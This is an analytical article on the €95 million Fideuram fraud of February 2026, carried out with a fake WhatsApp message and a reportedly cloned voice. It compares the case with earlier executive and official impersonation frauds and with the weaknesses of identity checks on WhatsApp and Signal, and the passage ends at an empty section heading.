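# The €95 million Fideuram voice-clone fraud and earlier deepfake impersonations of executives and officials

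## Executive-impersonation fraud before voice cloning

In executive-impersonation fraud, which police and banks also call CEO fraud, someone poses as a senior person, usually the head of a company, to obtain a payment. The fraudsters don't need to break into anything, because they persuade someone with authority over the money to send it. The bank receives what looks like an ordinary instruction from its customer. In February 2026, a fraud of this kind took about €95 million from Fideuram, the private bank of the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo, reportedly with the help of an AI copy of a lawyer's voice. The method long predates voice cloning, and most of it doesn't require AI.

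In police statistics, most of these cases fall under business email compromise, a wider category of payment fraud in which criminals use faked or hijacked business messages, with or without AI. The category also includes impersonation of suppliers. In 2015 an American company lost nearly $100 million to people who had created an email address to pose as one of its suppliers, according to Fortune's *U.S. Company Lost $100 Million To Email Fraud, U.S. Says* (2016). In 2018 criminals instead hacked an internal email account at the Saudi subsidiary of Maire Tecnimont, an Italian engineering group, and, according to the group, tricked the subsidiary into sending $5 million to a British bank.

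The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counted 24,768 complaints of business email compromise to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion. Only investment fraud caused larger total losses. The average loss was about $123,000 per complaint, so the frauds that make international news are a hundred or more times larger than average.

The two categories do not overlap completely. Posing as a government minister to get money from a rich private citizen is executive-impersonation fraud, since a minister is a senior person and the aim is a payment. But the FBI would probably count it under "government impersonation", a separate crime type with losses of $798 million in 2025.

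### Fakes and losses

Spoofing makes a message, call or email appear to come from someone else's number, account or address. It changes only the apparent sender, and a spoofed email can contain text that anyone could have typed.

Voice cloning uses AI and recordings of a person to produce speech that sounds like them. Recordings of prominent people are easy to find. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) mentions interviews, conferences and company videos. A deepfake is any AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Examples include a cloned voice reading out a payment order and a video call with a synthetic finance director. The term does not cover a human mimic on the telephone or a man in a mask.

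Press reports on a fraud often give only the gross loss or the net loss. The gross loss is all the money that left the victim's accounts, and the net loss is the part still unrecovered at the latest report. Il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) gives a gross loss of about €95 million for Fideuram, with at least €36 million still missing. Comparing one fraud's gross loss with another's net loss can rank them wrongly.

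### The standard script

Il Post describes the order of events at Fideuram as typical of CEO fraud, and the older cases support that description. CEO fraud is a form of social engineering, in which fraudsters use a believable story to get the victim to take the harmful step willingly.

Executive-impersonation fraud begins with a message in the name of a senior person, sent to someone who can move money or tell others to move it. This first message can be text alone, because few subordinates ask the head of the group for proof of identity, and a short email contains little to make them suspicious.

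The message describes a secret and urgent deal, often an acquisition or an investment abroad. The story is believable in large part because real acquisitions are frequently secret and urgent too. A manager who has worked on one will have kept quiet about it and paid to a deadline before. Secrecy also stops the victim from mentioning the deal to a colleague who would have spotted the fraud, and urgency leaves no time to reconsider.

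Fraudsters also prepare an explanation for why the money has to come from a particular account, because a careful victim will wonder about this. At Fideuram, the false chief executive said technical obstacles kept the parent company from paying. Descriptions of CEO fraud tend to omit this step, but it matters because it gives the victim a reason for the oddest feature of the request.

A supposed lawyer then supplies the paperwork and confirms that the deal is real. The same fraudsters play both the executive and the lawyer, and the victim reached the lawyer through them, but the victim believes that someone at a second organisation has independently confirmed the story. Finally, the fraudsters provide bank details for accounts abroad, often with the payment split into several transfers.

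### Maire Tecnimont, 2018

The Indian arm of Maire Tecnimont went through almost all of this in 2018, in a separate case from the hacked account in Saudi Arabia. The head of the Indian company received emails from an address that closely resembled that of the group's chief executive, Pierroberto Folgiero, followed by a series of conference calls about a "highly confidential" acquisition in China. SecureWorld, a security news site, quotes these details from the *Economic Times* of India, whose reporters had seen the police complaint. KnowBe4's *Chinese Hackers Take Phishing and CEO Fraud to Another Level*, a blog post from a company that sells security training, says several people on the calls posed as Folgiero, a top lawyer based in Switzerland and other senior executives. The callers said that regulatory problems prevented a transfer from Italy, so the Indian company would have to pay.

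It made three payments to banks in Hong Kong, which IBTimes India puts at $5.6 million, $9.4 million and $3.6 million, a total of $18.6 million. The fraudsters tried for a fourth, but the fraud had already come to light in December, when Franco Ghiringhelli, the chairman of Tecnimont SpA, visited India. Investigators found that the fraudsters had used false documents to open the receiving accounts and had withdrawn the money within minutes. The Swiss lawyer, "Luigi Corradi", did not exist. According to IBTimes India, the name seems to have come from a well-known Italian engineer and teacher who died in 1921.

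Nobody at the Indian company could have known what Corradi, the invented lawyer, sounded like, so any confident speaker could play him. Folgiero, the group's chief executive, was harder to impersonate, and it is unclear how the impostor managed it. Perhaps the head of a distant subsidiary had seldom heard him speak. On a call with several participants, each speaker who accepts the false chief executive as genuine also makes it more awkward for the victim to doubt him.

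The company dismissed its India chief and its head of accounts and finance, according to Little India's *How Chinese Hackers Pulled Off The Italian Con Job*. This suggests that the payments also went through the finance department, and that a second person's involvement did not stop them. The company called the affair a fraud, not a cyberattack, which seems more accurate than the headlines about hackers because the crime consisted mainly of emails and telephone calls.

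About €16 million is a better figure for the gross loss than the 18 million in il Giornale, which appears in a list of sums otherwise in euros and is probably the dollar figure in the wrong currency. *Chinese group swindles $18.5 million from Indian arm of Italian company* (2019), a Reuters story in Business Standard, gives the loss as 1.3 billion rupees, or $18.45 million. In its 2018 results, Maire Tecnimont (2019) recorded €16.2 million of expected insurance refunds for "an event that took place in India". The group's annual report gives the exact amount as €16.245 million and bases the expectation on legal advice and the group's insurance cover. At the exchange rate at the end of 2018, about $1.145 to the euro, $18.6 million comes to €16.24 million. The company's wording is vague, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

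Insurance would have covered most or all of the company's loss but would not have recovered any of the stolen money. No conviction seems to have followed, so the account of the calls still rests on a police complaint and news reports based on it.

### The fake Le Drian, 2015–2016

A French case is better established because two courts examined the evidence. It was also more ambitious, since the fraudsters impersonated Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister, whose face and voice anyone could check against the television news. Monaco Tribune's *Le Drian Case* (2020) dates the scheme to 2015 and 2016. The fraudsters telephoned wealthy people posing as the minister, and in some cases held video calls in which a man wore a silicone mask made to look like him. Agency reports say they used the mask "sometimes", while the BBC's *Le Drian case* says "often".

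According to press accounts, the supposed minister asked for money to ransom French hostages in the Middle East. This pretext fit the script closely because ransoms are urgent and secret. It also explained the strange route of the payment, since the French state does not officially pay ransoms and so would need a private person to do it.

Three victims lost about €55 million. One, the Aga Khan, the spiritual leader of the Ismaili Muslims, transferred €20 million in 2016, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Fraudsters who posed as French minister to steal €55 mil get jail* (2020). On 11 March 2020 a Paris court found Gilbert Chikli and Anthony Lasarevitsch guilty of organised fraud and of stealing Le Drian's identity. Both had denied the charges. Chikli, whom DW's *France* (2020) describes as the ringleader, received 11 years in prison and a €2 million fine; Lasarevitsch received seven years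 and a €1 million fine. The case also covered a plan to impersonate Prince Albert II of Monaco. On 9 September 2020 the Paris court of appeal reduced Chikli's term to ten years and confirmed Lasarevitsch's seven, as Courthouse News reported. Neither man was in court.

*Guilty* (Sitbon, 2020) reports that earlier scams had already made Chikli notorious in France, so some of his success may reflect long practice at persuading people.

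Unlike the manager in India, the victims did not work for the man being impersonated, and they had no job to lose by refusing Le Drian. The fraudsters relied instead on the authority of the French state and on a request that few people could check without breaking the secrecy they had just accepted. Private fortunes also tend to have fewer internal controls than companies do, so a rich person who decides to send €20 million may face little opposition.

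Some intelligent and well-advised people accepted a rubber face on a video call, presumably because they had already accepted the story around it. This does not show that most people would be fooled. The €55 million came from three people who paid, and the total does not reflect those who saw through the mask and ended the call. A crude disguise can make a fortune even if it very rarely works, provided each success brings in many millions.

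### What was left for AI to add

Human voices and a mask had been enough in these cases, so the use of a cloned voice in a later fraud does not by itself show that the fraud succeeded because of the clone. National statistics are of limited help. The FBI's 2025 figures include 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, of which 135 mentioned AI. Those 135 accounted for $30.3 million, about 1% of the losses in that category. Their average loss, roughly $224,000, was higher than the category average, but with so few complaints, a few large losses could explain the difference.

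These numbers are uncertain. The 2025 edition was the first to separate AI-related complaints, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* explains that the FBI's analysts applied the label only where the complainant had mentioned AI. The true share is therefore very likely higher. But some complaints may also be mislabeled as AI-related, because a victim who hears a skilled mimic today may well assume that software was responsible, which nobody would have done in 2018. The label also covers chatbot-written emails as well as cloned voices, so even an accurate count would not isolate the effect of voice cloning.

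The older frauds suggest how voice cloning might make a difference. The callers in the Maire Tecnimont case had to invent their lawyer, and they needed several people who could keep up their parts through a series of calls. A gang with voice-cloning software might need fewer people, and it could impersonate a real lawyer whose voice the victim knows, as reportedly happened at Fideuram. The older cases don't show whether the familiar voice persuaded a victim who would otherwise have refused or only reassured one who was already going to pay.

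## How €95 million left Fideuram

The money left Fideuram in February 2026, but the newspaper Corriere della Sera first reported it only on 25 September, in its print edition. By then the bank had recovered some of it, its chairman had resigned, and a Milan judge had ordered the seizure of €13 million in Portugal.

Corriere's account is the best known, because il Giornale, Il Post and other Italian outlets retold it the same day. A second account comes from a seizure decree of the Court of Milan, which *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) summarised five days later. The article reads like a machine translation from Italian. For example, it describes the lost millions as "missing from the appeal", a literal rendering of an Italian idiom for being unaccounted for. But it gives dates and amounts for the payments, and the amounts add up and fit the rounder figures published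 elsewhere. The two accounts agree in outline but differ on several details, including where most of the money went.

### The message

Paolo Molesini, Fideuram's chairman, was an experienced private banker. By October 2004 he was running private banking at Banca Intesa, which later became part of Intesa Sanpaolo, according to a photo caption in il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026).

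By Williams's account, Molesini received a WhatsApp message on 23 February from a man who introduced himself as Carlo Messina, the chief executive of Intesa Sanpaolo. The message did not come from the number Molesini had for Messina. He apparently noticed, but the familiar tone and the references in the message convinced him.

The supposed Messina wanted a series of urgent bank transfers. In Corriere's version, the pretext was that Intesa was about to miss a financial deal abroad, and that for technical reasons the money had to come from Fideuram's treasury, the department that manages the bank's own cash. Williams describes the deal as the acquisition of an international bank, and says the reason given for paying through the subsidiary was to keep the news from leaking.

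The fraudsters may well have given both reasons, a technical fault and a possible leak, over the three days. The leak would have been more useful to them because it would have given the chairman a reason not to ask the parent company about it, whereas he could have asked whether a technical fault had been fixed.

The amount did not reveal the fraud either. Il Post says that close to €100 million is normal for a deal of this kind and that a bank managing €450 billion could easily afford it. That comparison makes the sum look smaller than it was, because the €450 billion is clients' wealth, which the treasury can't spend. It would be better to compare the sum with the treasury's ordinary payments.

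### The lawyer and the paperwork

Molesini then received a telephone call from someone who seemed to be Paolo Nastasi, managing partner of the Italian arm of A&O Shearman, a large international law firm. The caller offered to act as intermediary in the deal. Molesini knew Nastasi personally and recognised his voice. Il Giornale reports that the real Nastasi was not involved and knew nothing about it.

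Emails that appeared to come from Nastasi's firm then named the companies and foreign accounts that were to receive the money. Williams also lists a confidentiality agreement for Molesini to sign, a power of attorney with the apparent signatures of Intesa's top management, and eleven payment instructions on the firm's headed paper. Eleven transfers went out, so each instruction probably matched one payment.

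The confidentiality agreement made a request for secrecy look like a legal duty. The power of attorney seemed to explain why an outside law firm was telling one Intesa company where to send money on behalf of another.

The headline and summary of Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Voce falsa dell'AD di Intesa con l'IA* (2026) say the fraudsters cloned Messina's voice. But the other Italian reports based on Corriere's, and Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), say they impersonated Messina in writing and the lawyer by phone. The most likely explanation is that a headline writer merged the faked message and the faked voice.

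### The order to pay

In Corriere's account, the fraudsters deceived only Molesini. He told Fideuram's finance director to make the transfers, and the finance director did so on his authority.

According to Williams, the head of finance and treasury had also received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief executive, who told him that Molesini would soon be in touch about urgent and confidential transfers. The translation leaves it unclear whether this was Messina again or the chief executive of Fideuram itself. When Molesini did get in touch, his request and the earlier message seemed to confirm each other.

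If this is right, the fraudsters deceived two people separately and used each to convince the other. Any doubts the finance director had would have been hard to settle by checking with Molesini, who gave him the order. Molesini was the real chairman and really wanted the payments made. A call to his usual number would have reached him, and he would have repeated the instruction in good faith.

It would also mean that the fraudsters had studied the bank, knew who would carry out a payment order from the chairman, and had that person's number. But only Williams reports the second message, so it is less certain than the rest of the sequence.

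### Three days of transfers

Williams gives the payments by day. The amount for 24 February is what remains after subtracting the other two days from the total.

| Date (2026) | Transfers | Destination | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | 1 | A Portuguese company's account at Banco BPI | €4.98 million |
| 24 February | 6 | Other Portuguese companies | about €47.6 million |
| 25 February | 4 | One company's account at the Bank of China in Hong Kong | €42.565 million |
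| Total | 11 | | €95.18 million |

The payments grew as the days went on. The first was just under €5 million, the next six averaged about €8 million, and the last four averaged more than €10 million. The fraudsters may have sent a smaller payment first to see whether it would go through, but eleven transfers are too few to prove this.

Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026) says the whole sum left within a few hours. The three-day version is more believable because it gives an amount for each stage and could explain the "few hours", since the first payment did leave on the same day as the first message. The difference affects how one judges the bank, because a fraud completed in a few hours leaves almost no time for second thoughts. This one seems to have lasted through two nights, with someone approving more payments on each of the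 following mornings.

The accounts also conflict over where the money went. Reuters and the outlets that follow Corriere report that it went mainly to China and Hong Kong. By Williams's figures, slightly more than half, about €52.6 million, went to Portugal. Some of the Portuguese money may have moved on to Asia later, or the reporters may have emphasised Asia because such a large sum came back from there. Williams's itemised figures seem safer to follow, though they come from a single article.

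### Following the money

Reuters reports that Fideuram quickly detected irregularities in the transfers, and il Giornale also says the bank's internal controls raised the alarm. Williams writes that the first warning came from Banco BPI, a Portuguese bank receiving the money, which told Fideuram on 25 February that the transactions looked suspicious, and that internal checks then uncovered the fraud. Both accounts could be true if Reuters and il Giornale are describing the checks that followed BPI's warning.

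The four payments to Hong Kong, which made up almost half of the loss, went out on the same day as that warning. It is unclear whether they went out before or after it.

Fideuram got back the payments that had gone to Hong Kong. It used the channels through which banks help one another stop suspect transfers, and according to il Giornale a bank in China blocked more than €40 million and returned it. Williams gives the exact sum as €42.565 million, which is everything that had gone to Hong Kong. The reports that mention China and those that mention Hong Kong are therefore probably referring to the same account.

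In Portugal, €13.1 million was still at Banco BPI when it was blocked. Milan's prosecutors then worked with magistrates in Lisbon through Eurojust, the EU agency that helps national prosecutors co-operate. In May 2026 the Milan judge Sonia Mancini signed a preventive seizure order, which freezes the money during the investigation.

The remainder had already passed quickly through foreign accounts and payment companies to cryptocurrency trading platforms. Some reports specify bitcoin, but Il Post calls the conversion to bitcoin only probable, and the word may mean cryptocurrency in general.

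If all the Hong Kong money came back, the €39.5 million still missing all went through Portugal. Accounts there received €52.6 million, of which €13.1 million was blocked. The press reports don't make this clear, and readers of the September coverage would naturally assume that the money disappeared in Asia. Timing may explain why the losses were in Portugal instead, since the fraudsters had one or two days to move the money there before anyone raised the alarm, but at most a few hours in Hong Kong.

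### How much is still missing

All the reports put the gross loss at about €95 million. They disagree about the rest.

| Source | Recovered or frozen | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | about €53 million | about €36 million |
| il Giornale, 26 September | €59 million | €36 million |
| Williams, from the decree | about €55.7 million | about €39.5 million |
| Il Fatto Quotidiano | not given | €39 million |

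Reuters' figures don't add up. Subtracting €53 million from €95 million leaves €42 million, which is €6 million more than the €36 million reported missing. The €53 million looks like the sum of two rounded amounts, €40 million from China and €13 million from Portugal, although il Giornale says more than €40 million came from China. Il Giornale's €59 million is consistent with €36 million missing, but perhaps only because someone subtracted one figure from €95 million to get the other. Williams's total is the most reliable of the three because it is the sum of separate amounts.

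The lower figure of €36 million may have begun as a minimum. Il Giornale first reported that "at least" €36 million was missing and already in cryptocurrency. That may have covered only the money investigators had traced by then, and later reports may have dropped the "at least". Alternatively, the authorities may have recovered a further €3.5 million between the decree in May and the news in September, in which case €59 million and €36 million would both be correct and the decree's figure would be out of date. Reuters and il Giornale mention no such recovery, which makes the first explanation a little more likely. Il Fatto Quotidiano was already reporting €39 million on the day the story broke, which also supports the higher figure.

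A larger uncertainty is whether frozen money counts as recovered. Reuters and Il Post count the money frozen in Portugal as recovered, though Il Post puts it at tens of millions, well above the €13 million in other reports. Freezing money only stops it from moving, and returning it to its owner takes a further decision. None of these reports says that Fideuram has the €13 million back in its accounts. The net loss is between €36 million and €39.5 million if frozen money counts as recovered, but was about €52.6 million on the decree's figures if only returned money counts.

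### How good the evidence is

The case has fewer independent sources than the amount of coverage suggests. Il Giornale, Il Post, Forbes Italia and Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e voce replicata con Ia* (2026) all credit Corriere, so they do not independently confirm the story. Reuters did its own reporting, and two unnamed sources familiar with the matter confirmed the main points, but they may also have talked to Corriere. Intesa Sanpaolo and Fideuram declined to comment, so the victim has given no public account.

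The seizure decree is stronger evidence. Il Giornale and Sky TG24 both mention it independently of Williams, and a judge had to be satisfied that there was a case for freezing the money. The decree is good evidence for the transfers and the amounts, but weaker evidence for what was said in private messages and calls. A judge signs such an order early in an investigation, largely on the prosecutors' evidence, and no trial has yet tested the evidence in this case.

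The use of AI is the least well supported part of the story. Il Giornale writes that the voice later turned out to be an AI reproduction, without explaining how anyone found out. Il Post attributes the claim to Corriere and puts it in the conditional, which Italian journalists use for unconfirmed information. Reuters attributes it to its sources. None of the three mentions a recording of the voice or a forensic analysis of it.

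Without a recording, the use of a cloned voice can only be inferred from the fact that Molesini thought he was speaking to Nastasi, who had not called. The inference is reasonable because Molesini knew Nastasi. But the evidence would be the same if the caller had been a gifted mimic, or even a fairly poor one, if Molesini had already accepted the story, as the victims of the fake Le Drian had. In describing this step, Williams calls the man an impostor using a real lawyer's name and emphasises the documents he sent, which made the story more convincing to Molesini.

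A perfect copy of a friend's voice is also the explanation that reflects least badly on everyone at the bank, because being fooled by one is easier to excuse than being fooled by a WhatsApp message from an unfamiliar number. Voice cloning may well be the most likely explanation, but the evidence that software produced the voice on the telephone is much weaker than the evidence that €95 million went out in eleven transfers.

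### The resignation and the Milan inquiry

Molesini resigned as chairman on 12 March 2026, fifteen days after the last transfer. The official statement cited personal reasons, and Fideuram offered no further explanation at the time. Williams writes that Molesini had to resign. The bank has not confirmed a connection with the fraud, though the dates make one plausible. According to il Giornale, the bank has taken no action against him.

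Reuters reports that prosecutors are not investigating Molesini or any other Fideuram executive. The people inside the bank appear to have been victims of the fraud, and no one has alleged that they took part in it.

The inquiry began when the Milan lawyer Guido Alleva filed a complaint. Two prosecutors, Alfonso Serritiello and Barbara Benzi, are in charge of it, and their colleague Eugenio Fusco coordinates their work. By late September they had placed one person, a foreign national living outside Europe, under formal investigation for suspected computer fraud. In Italy this is a preliminary step, not a charge. Sky TG24 adds that the person's name, which also appears in the seizure decree, might be fictitious, in which case the prosecutors may not yet know who any of the fraudsters are.

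They are still looking for the rest of the group and have asked several countries for judicial assistance, hoping to reach the cryptocurrency before its holders convert it to ordinary money. The same office is investigating frauds against two other banks that also reportedly involved cloned voices. As of 26 September, according to il Giornale, it had found no link between those cases and the Fideuram fraud.

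## False identities on WhatsApp and Signal

Molesini believed the false Messina message even though it came from a number he did not have for the chief executive. A stranger can use a chief executive's name and photograph on WhatsApp or on Signal, a smaller messaging app popular with officials and journalists. Both apps keep messages private, but neither company checks the identity of people with ordinary accounts.

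### What a sender's profile proves

Account holders choose their own profile name and photograph. Signal tells users on its help pages that it "does not verify profile names or identities". Some people put a green check mark in their name, where it can look like a badge from the company. In May 2026, after a series of attacks by people posing as Signal's support staff, the app began showing a "Name not verified" warning. It also added a second confirmation step before a user accepts a stranger's message, according to Help Net Security's *Signal responds to phishing attacks with new in-app security warnings*.

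The phone number is better evidence. To open a Signal account, a user enters a number and then a code that Signal sends to it by text message or phone call. WhatsApp registers users in much the same way. The account holder must therefore have controlled that number at the time, but the code does not show who they were. In its first warning about impersonated officials, in May 2025, the FBI noted that senders of fraudulent texts typically use software to generate numbers that belong to no particular phone or subscriber.

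A phone number identifies the sender only to someone who already knows whose it is. If the number is in the recipient's address book, the message appears under the saved name, in the same chat as earlier messages from that number. A message from an unknown number appears in a new chat, under a name and photograph the sender chose. The recipient can see the difference but can also assume that the sender is using a second phone, since senior people often have one.

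In June 2026 WhatsApp began letting people reserve usernames, which will allow them to chat without revealing their phone numbers. AppleInsider reported that the feature would launch later in the year. Daniel Kollberg, who runs the Norwegian app-security company Promon, told The National (2026) that hiding the number "removes a traceable identifier" and makes impersonation easier. His company sells app protection, so he has an interest in saying this, but he seems to be right. Which?, the British consumer organisation, expects fraudsters to register usernames that closely resemble the names of people and organisations their victims trust.

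WhatsApp also plans an optional key, a kind of password that new contacts will need in addition to the username. It will keep out some strangers, but people won't need it if they already have the user's phone number, as the Fideuram fraudsters had Molesini's.

### What encryption adds

WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, so only the devices in a chat can read its messages. Each account has a secret key, which stays on the user's devices, and a matching public key, which other people's apps use to encrypt messages to that account. The company that runs the app relays the encrypted messages but cannot read them.

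The exchange of public keys is the weak point. Someone who secretly gave Anna's phone a false key in place of Marco's could read her messages, encrypt them again with Marco's real key and send them on. To let users detect this, both apps compute a code from the keys at the two ends of the chat. Signal calls it a safety number and WhatsApp calls it a security code. If Anna and Marco see the same digits, nobody has swapped the keys.

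Few people compare long strings of digits, so both companies now also offer an automatic check. It relies on key transparency, a directory of accounts and their keys that outsiders can audit for tampering. Meta (2023), which owns WhatsApp, designed its version to work without the user doing anything. Signal's version works only when the app has the contact's phone number, so it may not be available in a chat that began with a username.

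These checks protect the connection even when the person at the other end is an impostor. Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* warns that a successful check does not confirm a real-world identity or prevent impersonation. If Molesini had checked the security code in his chat with the false Messina, it would have matched, because he was in fact connected to the fraudster's phone.

Comparing codes face to face is more useful. Signal's *What is a safety number?* states both that the number does not verify anyone's identity and that a match means the user is communicating with the right person. These statements seem to conflict, but both are true if the two people meet. Anna recognises Marco by sight, and the matching code links him to the account in her chat. She can then mark the chat as verified, and the mark stays until the code changes.

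If a chairman and a chief executive had done this on Signal, an impostor's message would arrive in a separate chat without the mark, but the chairman would still have to notice that it was missing. Users also add the mark themselves, and Signal warns that they can add it to any chat, including one with a scammer.

The apps can also show a notice when a contact's key changes. The change usually means that the contact has bought a new phone or reinstalled the app, but it can mean that someone else has taken over the account. Signal shows these notices automatically. WhatsApp leaves them off by default, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American non-profit that advises journalists on digital security. The notices cannot expose a new account under a false name, because the recipient's phone has no earlier key for that account.

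### Hijacked accounts

An impostor who takes over a real account is much more convincing, because the false message comes from a familiar number and appears in an existing chat, below genuine messages from the person being impersonated.

In February 2026, the month of the Fideuram fraud, Germany's domestic intelligence service and its cybersecurity office warned of attacks of this kind on politicians, military officers, diplomats and journalists. BfV and BSI's *Phishing über Messengerdienste* (2026) describes two methods. In one, the attackers pose as Signal's support staff and persuade the target to reveal a PIN or verification code, which lets them move the account to their own device. The owner loses access, so has a good chance of noticing. In the other, the target scans a QR code that links the attackers' device to the account. The owner keeps access and usually doesn't notice at first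 that someone else is reading the messages, including those from the previous 45 days. With either method, the attackers can write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name.

Key-change notices help mainly against the first method. If a contact's safety number changes, the two German agencies advise asking the contact about it on a different channel. The second method may not trigger a notice on Signal, which lists a new phone and a reinstalled app as the usual causes of a change and does not mention linked devices. On WhatsApp, adding a device can change the code, according to *About end-to-end encryption*, but a contact who has left the notices off won't see one.

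In March 2026, *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026), by the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, put the number of compromised accounts worldwide in the thousands. The attackers got in without breaking the apps' encryption, because the owners had given them access. Dutch intelligence services reported the same month that the victims included Dutch government employees, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Sounds Alarm Over Russian Intelligence Signal Phishing*.

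A likely attack on Julia Klöckner, the president of the German parliament, prompted a renewed warning in April, heise online's *Signal phishing warning* reported. In June, the FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026) attributed part of the campaign to officers of the FSB, Russia's security service. Issel and Dom's *Germany suspects Russia of Signal phishing attacks targeting politicians* (2026) notes that Moscow has repeatedly denied accusations of cyberattacks in Europe.

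The German agencies thought the aim was espionage but added that the method is simple enough for ordinary criminals to use. A payment request from a chief executive's own account would be harder to doubt than the message Molesini received.

### Officials impersonated for money

In early February 2025, fraudsters posing as Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister, asked some of the country's richest people to help free fictitious journalists who they said had been kidnapped in the Middle East. Gulf News' *Suspects identified in Italy minister fake voice scam* points out that the story was plausible because Iran had released an Italian journalist, Cecilia Sala, only weeks before. It also resembled the ransom story that the fake Le Drian had used ten years earlier.

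Fraudsters posing as ministry staff phoned from what looked like government numbers in Rome, then handed over to the supposed minister, who explained that the government could not be seen to take part, according to tech360.tv's summary of Reuters' reporting. They probably spoofed the numbers. The number shown on an ordinary call is weaker evidence of identity than the number behind a WhatsApp account, because a caller can fake the displayed number without controlling the line.

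A man calling himself Crosetto's secretary instead asked for the top management of the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica to ring back urgently on a Belgian number, saying the minister was at a NATO meeting. Anyone who rang that number would have reached the fraudsters again, even if ringing back felt like a precaution. The company did not fall for the call, which its security manager described in an Italian news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

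Other targets included Giorgio Armani, Patrizio Bertelli of Prada and Diego Della Valle of Tod's. Only Massimo Moratti, an oil businessman and former owner of the football club Inter Milan, is known to have paid. L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto* reports that he made two transfers of just over €470,000 each to a Dutch account, believing that he would get the money back. ANSA (2025) reported that the fraudsters allegedly asked him for another million.

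Milan prosecutors had found and blocked the money by 12 February, about a week after the payments. Il Giornale reports that they later returned almost all of it to him. Investigators identified two Dutch suspects, both with criminal records.

Fraudsters in Singapore used WhatsApp for a more elaborate version in May 2026. They posed as Wong Hong Kuan, the Secretary to the Cabinet, using his photograph, and invited a victim to a meeting with the prime minister, Lawrence Wong. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026), they then sent an email requesting urgent funding because of the situation in the Strait of Hormuz. They included a letter of guarantee, apparently signed by the prime minister, that promised repayment within 15 business days. The victim signed a confidentiality agreement, as the Fideuram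 fraudsters had wanted Molesini to do three months earlier.

The victim then joined a Zoom call that seemed to include the president, the prime minister, the Canadian foreign minister and representatives of the investment company BlackRock. Afterwards a supposed lawyer contacted him and persuaded him to pay, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026). He sent at least S$4.9 million to a company account. He discovered the fraud on 14 May, when he became uneasy and contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet.

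The police think the fraudsters chose business people who had dealt with government officials before. To them, a message from the Secretary to the Cabinet would be unusual but plausible. The police charged three people with SIM card offences in connection with earlier cases that followed the same pattern, which suggests that the fraudsters took some trouble to obtain phone lines that did not lead back to them.

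The request was easier for Moratti and the Singapore victim to accept because each man thought he was making a short-term loan to a government.

### Officials impersonated for information and access

In the best-known American cases, the impostors seem to have wanted something other than an immediate payment. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that someone posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had texted and called senators, governors and business executives. The texts and calls did not come from her number. Wiles told associates that someone had hacked the contacts on her personal phone (Krebs on Security, 2025), which would explain how the impostor had so many powerful people's private numbers.

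A White House official confirmed the investigation. The FBI did not suspect a foreign state and was still trying to work out what the impostor wanted, according to the Washington Examiner's *FBI investigating messages sent to politicians from someone impersonating Susie Wiles*. The impostor used a stolen contact list to reach the right people, but some of the messages contained questions to which Wiles would already have known the answers.

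The next month someone opened a Signal account under the name "marco.rubio@state.gov" and used it to pose as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. These details come from a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*.

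The name was a clever choice because a state.gov email address looks like proof of employment. A person normally needs an account at state.gov to send email from such an address, but a Signal display name is only text that the account holder has typed.

The department thought the impostor wanted information or access to accounts. One official called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated", according to Lee (2025), in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*. Two days later, Goldman (2025) found no public evidence that the messages had fooled anyone. But a minister who had disclosed something confidential would have little reason to announce it, so the lack of public evidence is less reassuring here than in a fraud where money goes missing.

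Both cases resemble a wider campaign about which the FBI has issued two warnings. In May 2025 it said that people had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior officials since April. The senders tried to win the target's trust before sending a malicious link disguised as a way to move to another messaging platform. The FBI did not immediately answer questions about how many people had received the messages or who was responsible, according to techpartner.news' *Malicious actors use AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says*.

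By December the FBI had traced the activity back to at least 2023. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) adds that the impostors usually begin with an ordinary text message and almost immediately ask to continue on Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp. The FBI doesn't explain why they switch apps, but one likely reason is that encryption hides their messages from outsiders.

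On WhatsApp or Signal, the impostor may talk about trade policy, offer a meeting with the president or mention a seat on a company's board. The impostor may then ask for copies of passports, transfers to foreign banks or codes that give access to the victim's contact list. Some impostors ask for an introduction to someone the victim knows. If the victim agrees, the next target hears of the false official from a real acquaintance and has much less reason to be suspicious.

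A campaign can therefore do serious harm without any recorded loss of money. A stolen contact list shows who knows whom and how to reach them privately, and the FBI warned that criminals could use such details to impersonate the contacts and ask for money. The German agencies were similarly worried that one hijacked account could expose everyone in a group chat. Different people may steal the information and commit the payment fraud, months apart, so nobody may ever connect the two. It is unclear how the Fideuram fraudsters got their private numbers.

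### How far AI was involved

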